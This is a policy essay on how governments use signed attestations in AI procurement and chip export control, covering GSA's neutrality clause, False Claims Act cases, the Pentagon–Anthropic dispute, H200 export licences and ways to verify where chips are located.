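GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) would have given the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. A developer whose policy bars some lawful kind of surveillance, for instance, would have had to sell the government a product that didn't enforce that policy. The draft would also have banned foreign AI components and made vendors liable for the cost of removing a system if the government terminated the contract over the neutrality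 principles.

After heavy criticism, GSA published a softer version in June. The new version limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before they owed removal costs.

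GSA issued the current version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", an agency-wide departure from GSA's own purchasing regulations. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations after another round of public comment.

The neutrality duty has mostly been removed. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes its replacement, a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and the model takes in or outputs government data. The government has kept the right to run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and can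 suspend use of the model at any time.

Under this clause, contractors send notices when certain events occur rather than renewing a statement. They must give notice within seven days if a change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Because that deadline depends on actual knowledge, a contractor that doesn't look for violations may have none to report.

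In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the old requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries that an official could apply the words "ideological content" to almost anything.

### How the law punishes a false statement

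Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers had cheated the Union army. To win a case today, the government has to show that a company knowingly made a false claim for payment, or a false statement in support of one, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it mattered to the government's decision to pay. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth also count as knowing. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

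Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf. The government decides whether to take over the case, and the whistleblower typically gets 15 to 30% of the money recovered, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026).

A company can break this law without signing a false certificate. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) settled the point. A teenager in Massachusetts had died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic, and her parents learned that only one of the five people who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had never stated on its bills to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, that its staff were licensed, but it had used billing codes for particular kinds of treatment and staff.

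The Supreme Court held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent if it names specific services without disclosing the breach of an important requirement, because the omission makes the bill a misleading half-truth. Lawyers call this theory implied certification. Under it, an AI vendor's invoice for "a language model meeting the contract's requirements" could be a false claim even if nobody signed a statement about the model.

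The Court also made materiality hard to prove. In a phrase quoted in National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026), it required the broken term to be "so central to" the contract that the government would have refused to pay had it known of the breach. Calling a term material in the contract helps the government's case but doesn't decide it. If officials knew about the breach and kept paying in full, that is very strong evidence that they didn't consider it important.

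LOGZONE, a small logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 on the Pentagon's cybersecurity scale in October 2021. Government assessors put its score at −170 in February 2024. The company settled in June 2026 without a whistleblower having come forward. Mondaq's *Logged Out* (2026) gives the sums involved.

1. The Navy had paid LOGZONE about $682,000 under two contracts.
2. The settlement counted $253,572 of that as restitution, or 37% of the payments.
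3. LOGZONE paid exactly double that sum, $507,144.
4. At trial, a court could have tripled the same loss, to $760,716. Had it treated everything the Navy paid as lost, the figure would have been $2,046,000.
5. If the company had sent 40 invoices, the highest penalty of about $29,000 each would have added $1.16 million, for a total of about $3.2 million.

The company therefore paid about a sixth of its worst case. If it earned a 10% profit on the work, the settlement was still more than seven times that profit. Under the earlier inequality, and counting only that profit, a false signature was financially worthwhile if the chance of detection was below about 13%. The threshold was higher if lying also saved the company the cost of better security.

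LOGZONE might have had a reasonable defence at trial. The Navy kept paying it until at least March 2025, more than a year after government assessors gave it a score of −170. Its lawyers could have argued under *Escobar* that these payments showed the score didn't matter much to the Navy, though the Navy might have replied that its paying officers never saw the assessment.

The biggest settlement of this kind came in November 2026, when ILC Dover and a sister company, which make defence and aerospace equipment, agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) reports that outside consultants had told the companies that dozens of required controls were missing. ILC's former director of security sued after raising the problems internally without result, and will receive $2.35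 million. Executives can usually overrule well-informed employees like him, but the whistleblower provisions gave him a lawful way around them that Richard Barlow never had. He also sued an accredited security assessor that had worked for ILC, but dropped that claim after the government joined the case only against ILC.

Arnold & Porter count 17 settlements since the Justice Department began a campaign against cyber fraud in 2021, and whistleblowers started 11 of the cases. Cybersecurity accounted for only $52 million of the record $6.8 billion recovered under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2025, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026). The government may now have to rely more on lawsuits to enforce its cybersecurity rules, because the Pentagon paused the outside assessments in its contractor cybersecurity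 programme last summer to review them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026).

### Why neutrality is hard to prosecute

All 17 settlements concern cybersecurity, and there seems to be no public case yet about an AI model's political neutrality. A prosecutor who brought one would struggle to prove each element the Act requires.

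It is easier to show that an attestation is false when it can be checked against a list of requirements. LOGZONE reported a score of 110, and an assessor using the same list gave it −170. A promise that a model is neutral is harder to check. Suppose a test finds that the model refuses 6 of 200 requests favouring one party and 12 of 200 favouring the other. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven, even if the model treated the parties identically. The government's expert would call it bias, while the vendor's would call it noise or say that one side's requests were nastier. Courts disagree about whether a reasonable difference of expert opinion can make a statement false. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that it couldn't, in a case about doctors who certified patients for hospice care. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in 2020.

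Proving that a vendor knowingly made a false claim is no easier. In *SuperValu* (2023) the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the company itself believed when it made the claim. A vendor that has documented its own bias tests and sincerely believes in its model is hard to hold liable.

Materiality may be the weakest point. The Energy Department has written "material" into its clause, but a defence lawyer would point out that GSA, which buys for much of the government, considered the same principles in September and required only reasonable efforts. The lawyer would also ask whether any agency had ever stopped paying for a model because of its politics.

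Some of the surrounding duties are much easier to enforce. If a vendor submits a summary of bias tests it never ran, the lie can be proved. A drafter who wants an enforceable neutrality rule should therefore have the signer attest to a specific test, including the model version, prompts, date and results. This would show only how the model did on those prompts, not that it is neutral, but a court could examine it.

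Officials can still act on a contested promise without going to court, by suspending the model or letting the contract lapse, and the vendor can hardly prove them wrong. The certifications about El Salvador and Mexico were similarly vague, but here the company signs and its government customer decides what the promise means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the softened GSA wording broadly.

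### What the government may make a contractor certify

The leading test of how far such demands can go concerns anti-discrimination law rather than AI. On 21 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to put two terms into every contract and grant. The recipient must certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, and agree that its compliance with that law is material to payment for the purposes of the False Claims Act.

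This exposes recipients to triple damages over a disputed legal question, although it formally adds no new duty because discrimination was already illegal. The administration considered many common diversity programmes unlawful but did not give recipients a list. A university that ran a mentoring scheme for women engineers could either drop the scheme or keep it, sign, and risk a fraud suit.

Courts have split. In February 2025 a federal judge in Baltimore blocked the certification, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment right to free speech. An appeals court soon suspended his order and threw it out in February 2026, reasoning that nobody has a constitutional right to break discrimination law, so the government may require a promise not to break it. Recipients who think the administration misreads the law can say so if it brings a case against them. But a judge in Chicago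 had barred the Labor Department in April 2025 from demanding the certification while the case went on. He was troubled that the government would not explain what it considered illegal, and that the promise covered everything a recipient did, including work without federal funding.

Executive Order 14398 of 26 March 2026 has since led to a more specific standard clause on the subject for contractors. GSA immediately applied the clause to all its contracts under the main federal purchasing regulation, but told staff to wait for further clearance before fully enforcing it. More litigation followed.

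The appeals court's reasoning is convincing, but it leaves the recipient with the risk of misreading the law. The False Claims Act reduces that risk a little, because an honest and reasonable misreading is hard to call a knowing lie. A legal defence still costs money, though, and some organisations will cancel lawful programmes to avoid needing one.

For AI vendors, the dispute suggests a distinction between contract terms about the product and terms about the company. The government can ordinarily specify what it buys, including a neutral chatbot for federal staff. Requiring a developer to promise neutrality in the version it sells to the public would look much more like control of speech outside the contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule that required groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The distinction is harder to apply to a developer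 that sells one model to everyone, because changing it for the government may change it for all users.

### The rise and fall of the secure software form

The government recently ran a full attestation regime for software, which lasted less than four years. In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into an update to SolarWinds network software, which many federal agencies used. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 started work on standards for developing software securely. In September 2022 the budget office told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to following them.

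The common form arrived in March 2024. A chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, signed that it:

- built the software in protected environments, with safeguards such as separate systems and multi-factor logins
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy
- tracked where its own code and outside components came from, to the greatest extent feasible
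- used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities.

Agencies had to collect the forms for critical software by June 2024 and for other software by September. A producer that couldn't sign could instead send a plan for closing the gaps, and the agency could then ask the budget office for more time.

Phrases like "good-faith effort" gave signers a lot of room for interpretation, and nobody routinely checked their answers. On 16 January 2025, four days before he left office, Biden ordered that producers send evidence with their forms and that the government's civilian cyber defence agency check a sample. Officials would publish the results and could refer failures to the Attorney General. Producers that failed the check would have risked public embarrassment.

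Trump deleted the plan on 6 June 2025, before it started. The White House called it unproven and burdensome, and said it put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. On 23 January 2026 the budget office cancelled the 2022 mandate itself for much the same reasons. It added that the mandate had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form.

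The complaint about paperwork was fair, because thousands of producers signed, or prepared to sign, a statement that even the worst of them could have signed. The complaint that the method was unproven is weaker, because the administration had removed the evidence step that could have shown whether the statements were true. Cancelling the common form may not cut the paperwork, since a company selling to 20 agencies could now face 20 sets of questions. It also takes away a dated statement signed by a named person, which prosecutors find useful.

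Few people defended the form when it was dropped. Companies disliked it, agencies learned little from it, and there seems to be no public record of a producer losing a sale for refusing to sign. A rule on model weights would be open to the same criticism if it required signatures first and left the checks for later.

### How the terms reach companies that never sign

Many agencies get AI models through another company. A small firm might sell an agency an assistant for handling benefit claims, built on a large developer's model that runs on a third company's cloud. The small firm signs the federal contract, although it knows the least about the model.

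Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains how government requirements can reach a developer that never signs a government contract. Sometimes the government orders contractors to pass terms down to their subcontractors, a practice called flow-down. The Energy Department's neutrality clause, for example, applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such an order, the contractor risks liability under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes its own statements to the government false. It therefore has strong reason to write the same duties into its subcontracts, its reseller agreements and its terms for access to the model.

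Tillipman also describes how an agency can give bidders a better score for taking part in a nominally voluntary programme, such as the testing of frontier models under an executive order of June 2026. Over time, participation can become a minimum requirement. Her examples include the government's security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and later became law.

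Vought acknowledged that what a reseller can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. For the same reason, some of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed couldn't describe their product's training data. A developer with millions of customers has little need to negotiate special terms with a firm of 20 people, which then has to drop out or sign on trust.

GSA's present clause eases this somewhat. The June draft sorted suppliers into four roles, each with its own companion clause. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the resulting duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download. Such a developer may not know who is using its model, so there is nobody to sign. Under the September version, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. The rules on foreign control do not pass down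 to fully open models, whose makers also publish their code and data. Models with only their weights published are not exempt, but a developer that only publishes weights never handles government data and may fall outside the duty anyway.

The contractor remains responsible for the whole, but has to use only "best efforts" in vetting its suppliers. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that it can demonstrate this with attestations from the subcontractors. The government checks neither the contractor's statement nor the subcontractors'. If the developer lies in its statement, it can be directly liable under the False Claims Act, which also covers anyone who causes a false claim. That threat depends on the statement being specific enough to prove false. A prosecutor could do little with a developer's assurance to a reseller that its model is "designed with security in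 mind", but could check each entry in a copy of the register of everyone who can read the weights.

### Refusing the terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers AI in national security. It requires defence and intelligence agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. To the extent the law permits, the agencies must end contracts with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor.

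Agency heads can make exceptions of up to one year where national security requires the relationship. They must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days, and can't delegate the task. This is close to a recurring attestation by a government about a named AI developer, though the memorandum doesn't call it that, because a senior official goes on record and the contract is at risk once the year runs out. But the official vouches that the government needs the company, not that its models are safe. The memorandum doesn't specify whether an exception can be renewed.

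CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination rule largely as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Agencies across the government were also ordered to stop using the company's technology.

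When Tillipman wrote about the dispute in June, a court had temporarily blocked both measures. Anthropic's position has since worsened, although a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

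Almost any developer that hosts or updates its own model has the ability the majority objected to. Anthropic seems to have stood out because it refused the terms, and it lost far more than the contract at issue as a result. Tillipman thinks the other frontier developers took note. That is plausible, but they also want federal business and might have accepted the same terms without that warning.

The case also shows the limits of that pressure. Breaking Defense reported in June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that the memorandum allowed for a waiver that could cover this use. As with the drug-producing countries that Washington needed too much to penalise, the threat was weakest where the government most needed the supplier. Anthropic could also pay for lawsuits in two courts at once. A small vendor with one federal customer would have neither advantage,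 and would probably sign any attestation the government required, whether or not it was true.

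## What is signed to obtain advanced AI chips

A developer that can do without federal contracts still needs computing power. Developers train and run the most capable models on a few kinds of chip, mostly Nvidia's. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of these chips, deciding which sales need a licence and what the people involved must declare.

The main rule now in force took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it covers chips going to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)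 equates this to the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of smuggling.

| Document | Who provides it | What it covers | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The foreign data centre, to the exporter | Who owns or controls the data centre's customers | Before shipment | In force |
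| Monthly report | Companies using the exemption for US-headquartered buyers in the five countries | What they sold, to whom and when | Every month | In force |
| H200 certifications | The exporter and a testing laboratory | Supply, performance, buyers and security | With each licence application, and before export | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Data-centre usage report | The approved data centre | Chips held, how it uses them, and its customers | Every six months | Abolished in November 2026 |
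| Security attestation | An accredited outside assessor | The data centre's security | Every year | Never enforced, and abolished in November 2026 |

The monthly report is the closest thing in this table to a recurring attestation condition that still operates. Chips can go to the five countries without a licence if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and a report arrives by the first business day of the next month. But the report covers the sale, not the use, so it would still be accurate if someone trucked the chips out of the data centre a week later.

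The customer checks have no fixed interval. But if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters therefore have to treat missing information as a warning sign.

### A buyer's promise and a host government's assurance

An end-use statement is a buyer's signed declaration of what it will do with the goods. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) contains a typical one, from a programme that the bureau opened to foreign data centres in October 2024. A validated end user is a buyer that the government approves in advance, so that sellers don't need a new licence for every shipment. To apply, someone with authority to bind the company had to sign, on its letterhead, that it:

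- understood that US export rules applied to the chips and prohibited diverting them
- would use them only for permitted purposes
- would keep the required records
- would let US officials inspect on site.

Only the first item was a fact on the day of signing. The others were promises, which a buyer could make sincerely and later break, so the programme added reports on things that had already happened. Every six months, an approved data centre would list the chips it held, when they had arrived, who had received them, how it was using the computing power, and who its customers were. An inspector could check each of these against a delivery note or a bill.

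Reviewers from several departments also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. A company that wanted approval had to get its own government to approach the Commerce and State Departments. American inspectors have no legal powers in another country, so the most useful part of an assurance is probably the host's agreement to let them in and share customs records. A general promise of good conduct is much less useful. Pakistan broke the assurances about uranium enrichment that General Zia gave Washington. The host of a large data centre also has a stake in the approval, because it wants the investment and jobs.

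The programme had an older branch for chip factories in China, which let companies such as Samsung and SK hynix import American equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 the bureau ended this privilege for foreign-owned factories. Its announcement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), called the privilege a loophole that put US companies at a disadvantage, and did not accuse the factories of breaking their promises. The companies had 120 days to get ordinary licences, which the bureau said it would grant for running existing plants but not for expanding or upgrading them. A buyer deciding whether to spend heavily on compliance would notice that keeping their promises had not protected the factories' status.

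### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, was the most ambitious attempt so far to trade chips for security promises. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, would have had easy access. China and other countries under arms embargoes would have faced a presumption of refusal, and most other countries would have had a quota.

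Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 H200s. A government could get up to twice that by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. That wording has the same weakness as "cooperated fully", and US officials alone would decide whether an assurance was good enough.

A company could exceed its country's quota by becoming a validated end user. By 2027 a data-centre company from outside the partner countries could have installed up to 5,064 million units (about 320,000 H200s) in each country where it was approved, more than six times the basic national quota. It could do so only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, which either government could end.

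The conditions survive in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, and several of them come close to the checkable draft of the model-weights statement:

- Each February and August, the company would account for its chips facility by facility, including any that it had lost, broken or resold.
- Each year, an accredited assessor would attest that its data centres met a demanding federal security standard. The assessor must already have certified a cloud provider at that level.
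- The company would keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated machines that held nobody else's data.
- It would limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

An inspector can check the last condition by reading the limit from the settings and dividing the file size by it. At roughly 63 kilobytes a second, for example, stealing a one-terabyte file would take six months, or about 15.8 million seconds.

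Small buyers had a simpler route. A company could buy up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H200s, if it certified that it had not exceeded the limit. Each seller had to send the buyer's certificate to the bureau within 30 days, so if a buyer told five sellers the same lie, the bureau would have received five contradictory certificates. A smuggler could still have evaded the limit by buying through several companies.

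On 12 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so nobody knows how well these requirements would have worked. Companies would have had to start complying by 15 May 2025 and to meet the main security conditions by January 2026. Allies and American AI companies had argued that the rule would weaken US competitiveness, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). The older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

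The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed it along with the 2024 data-centre programme. The rule also removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, although officials had used other export powers against two Anthropic models in June.

### H200 sales to China

The H200 is a powerful Nvidia chip, though two generations behind the company's newest. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to sell the chip to China. It then agreed to consider applications case by case if the exporter provided nine certifications with supporting material. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the certifications, which differ a lot in how much the exporter can know about what it is certifying.

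Some of the attestations concern the exporter's own business. It must report how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, and show that sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need. The computing power it sends to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. That limit is easy to check from sales records. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, got permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each. If all ten had bought the maximum, American customers would have needed to receive 1.5 million H200s.

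A laboratory vouches for the chips' performance. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale apart from its fee. It can test a sample from each shipment if it picks the sample itself. The exporter chooses the laboratory, much like the old arrangement in Gujarat, but the danger is smaller here because any competent engineer could repeat the measurement and the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

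The certifications that matter most for security concern the buyer, and the exporter mostly has to rely on what the buyer tells it. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't share the weights of models trained on the chips with undisclosed users without permission. The bureau says it will routinely check that relevant certifications are accurate, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But Nvidia can't see who logs in to a server in Shenzhen, and the bureau would need Chinese cooperation to inspect it.

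The exporter signs once, before the chips ship. None of the nine certifications requires the buyer to report again a year later, which would have been the obvious way to learn whether the buyer was still checking its customers.

The sales went badly, for reasons that had little to do with false certifications. Chinese companies held back after guidance from their own government, which reportedly feared that the chips had hidden vulnerabilities, partly because they had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect a 25% charge. The testing rule also requires them to pass through the United States, so the testing that reassures Washington could plausibly make Beijing more suspicious.

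Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November the company told investors it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

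### Approvals in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got much easier terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's then-newest chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed the UAE's government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to receive advanced chips without a licence or a limit on the number.

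G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts. To keep their status, the two companies have to become American companies by then or apply again. The expiry forces a decision on a known date, as a recurring attestation condition would, but no one has to sign anything about where the chips are or who has used them. Separate agreements may require some reporting.

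The stated reasons for the change mostly concern the alliance. The rule cites the UAE's help to US military operations, its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States, and its export controls. The bureau's announcement adds that the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American infrastructure. Because the rule gives these reasons openly, nobody had to sign a doubtful factual claim, unlike with the Mexico drug certifications. However, readers learn little about security from these reasons.

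The approval doesn't override the rules on prohibited uses, which since November include the control on remote access. A supplier that knew G42 was renting a Chinese company more than 750 chips' worth of computing power would still need a licence.

No American rule in force seems to require a host government to sign an assurance before its companies can get chips. For the five countries that now need licences, the bureau considers how good their export controls are and how well they cooperate on enforcement. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Those figures could be more useful than a diplomatic assurance, because comparing them could expose a data centre that declares 5,000 chips but draws enough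 power for 20,000.

### What smuggling cases show

In October 2025 Hao Global, a small Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and hid their destination, and more than $50 million in payment came from China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan and Thailand, and that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of Sandkyan, a company that did not exist.

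Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions two other prosecutions. One, from November 2025, concerns chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia. In the other, from March 2026, the Justice Department accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy servers for auditors to inspect after the real ones were gone.

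In these accounts, the buyers were already lying when they signed, often through companies that existed only to buy chips. Such a company risks almost nothing by signing, since it can shut down before anyone collects a fine, so it will sign nearly every time. An end-use statement alone therefore gives an exporter almost no reason to trust an unknown buyer. It still helps prosecutors, because it records the false claim and who made it.

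Court cases can't show how common false statements are, because they include only smugglers who got caught. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks that each handled deals worth more than $100 million. Rounds's bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information and bar employers from punishing them. It has passed the Senate but not the House.

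Large exporters have much more to lose than shell companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping about $126 million of machines to a blacklisted Chinese company through its Korean subsidiary. That was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Suppose an exporter earns $50 of profit on every $100 of chips, and would lose that profit and pay the maximum penalty if caught. By the earlier inequality, breaking the rules is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 50 ÷ (50 + 200), or 20%. Bosch, which reported its own violations, agreed in June to a penalty of half the value of the goods. If every exporter could expect that rate, the threshold would rise to 50%. The discount gives companies a reason to confess, but only if they think the bureau might find out anyway.

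Applied Materials also has to run several audits of its export compliance and send certifications to the bureau every year. So the bureau does use recurring attestations, in this case as part of a punishment.

### Checking a declaration about computing power

Suppose the operator of a data centre in Singapore declares that the site holds 20,000 H200s and that no Chinese company uses more than the permitted amount. An inspector would need to check how many chips are there, where they are, what software they run and who the customers are.

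A registry of serial numbers makes it possible to check the quantity of chips. The manufacturer records each chip it sells, the data centre records each chip it receives, and comparing the lists reveals any mismatch. Inspectors needn't look at every chip. If 5% are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But a serial number on a label proves little if someone can print labels or build dummy servers. An inspector can instead send each sampled chip a fresh random number to sign with the secret key that the manufacturer built into it, which a dummy server doesn't have.

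The inspector also has to choose the sample on the day of the inspection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version of a bill on chip smuggling asks for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or unannounced. Rehman admits to having no legal background, but is right that operators could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming.

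A timed version of the same exchange can check location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. The Chinese coast is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a round trip over that distance takes at least about 20 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but they can't make it look closer because they can't speed up the signal. A disconnected chip doesn't answer, so the rule has to treat a missing answer as a reason to investigate.

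The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't confirm his account. The physics is simple, but maintaining enough trusted servers near data centres and keeping the secret keys safe are probably harder.

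Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose security mechanisms on exported chips. The department could choose among inspections, timed signals and written attestations by companies. If it chose attestations alone, companies would sign one more document of the kind that smugglers already fake.

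Location checks don't detect remote use. A chip can stay in Singapore while engineers in Beijing use it every day. Hardware attestation helps a little more, because it can show that a server is running approved software, and that software could log each job. The log would still show only an account name, not who was using the account. The method also depends on attackers never getting the signing keys. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted such keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a dishonest data-centre operator would have.

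That leaves workload records, which inspectors can compare with bills and electricity use. The comparison has to be quite exact, because 750 chips are less than 4% of the capacity of a data centre with 20,000. An inspector who can account for 90% of the chip-hours, and has to take the operator's word that the rest were idle, can't rule out a breach of the remote-access rule.

The inspector can be more confident about a very large training run. An H200 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that is useful during training. At that rate, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, while all 20,000 would take about 145 days. The unexplained 10% could therefore include a prohibited customer's use, but not a run of that size completed within the year. So a drafter could ask for a precise declaration about big training runs and accept a rougher one about smaller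 customers.

### Whether conditions give leverage after a sale

Supporters of conditions argue that a seller has the most power before delivery and should use it to keep some influence afterwards. The November rule tries to do this. Chips already in a foreign data centre can come under a new licence requirement if the operator starts renting them to restricted companies. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Even where American officials can't inspect a data centre, they can refuse it future shipments, and it has to buy new chips every few years to stay competitive.

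One objection is that the United States can't enforce this abroad. The bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the renter never receives a chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also backed a bill to give it such authority, apparently because it thought it had none. The bureau's announcement describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A foreign operator facing a fine would surely raise all of this in court. Refusing it new chips would be easier, since that takes only a decision about the next licence.

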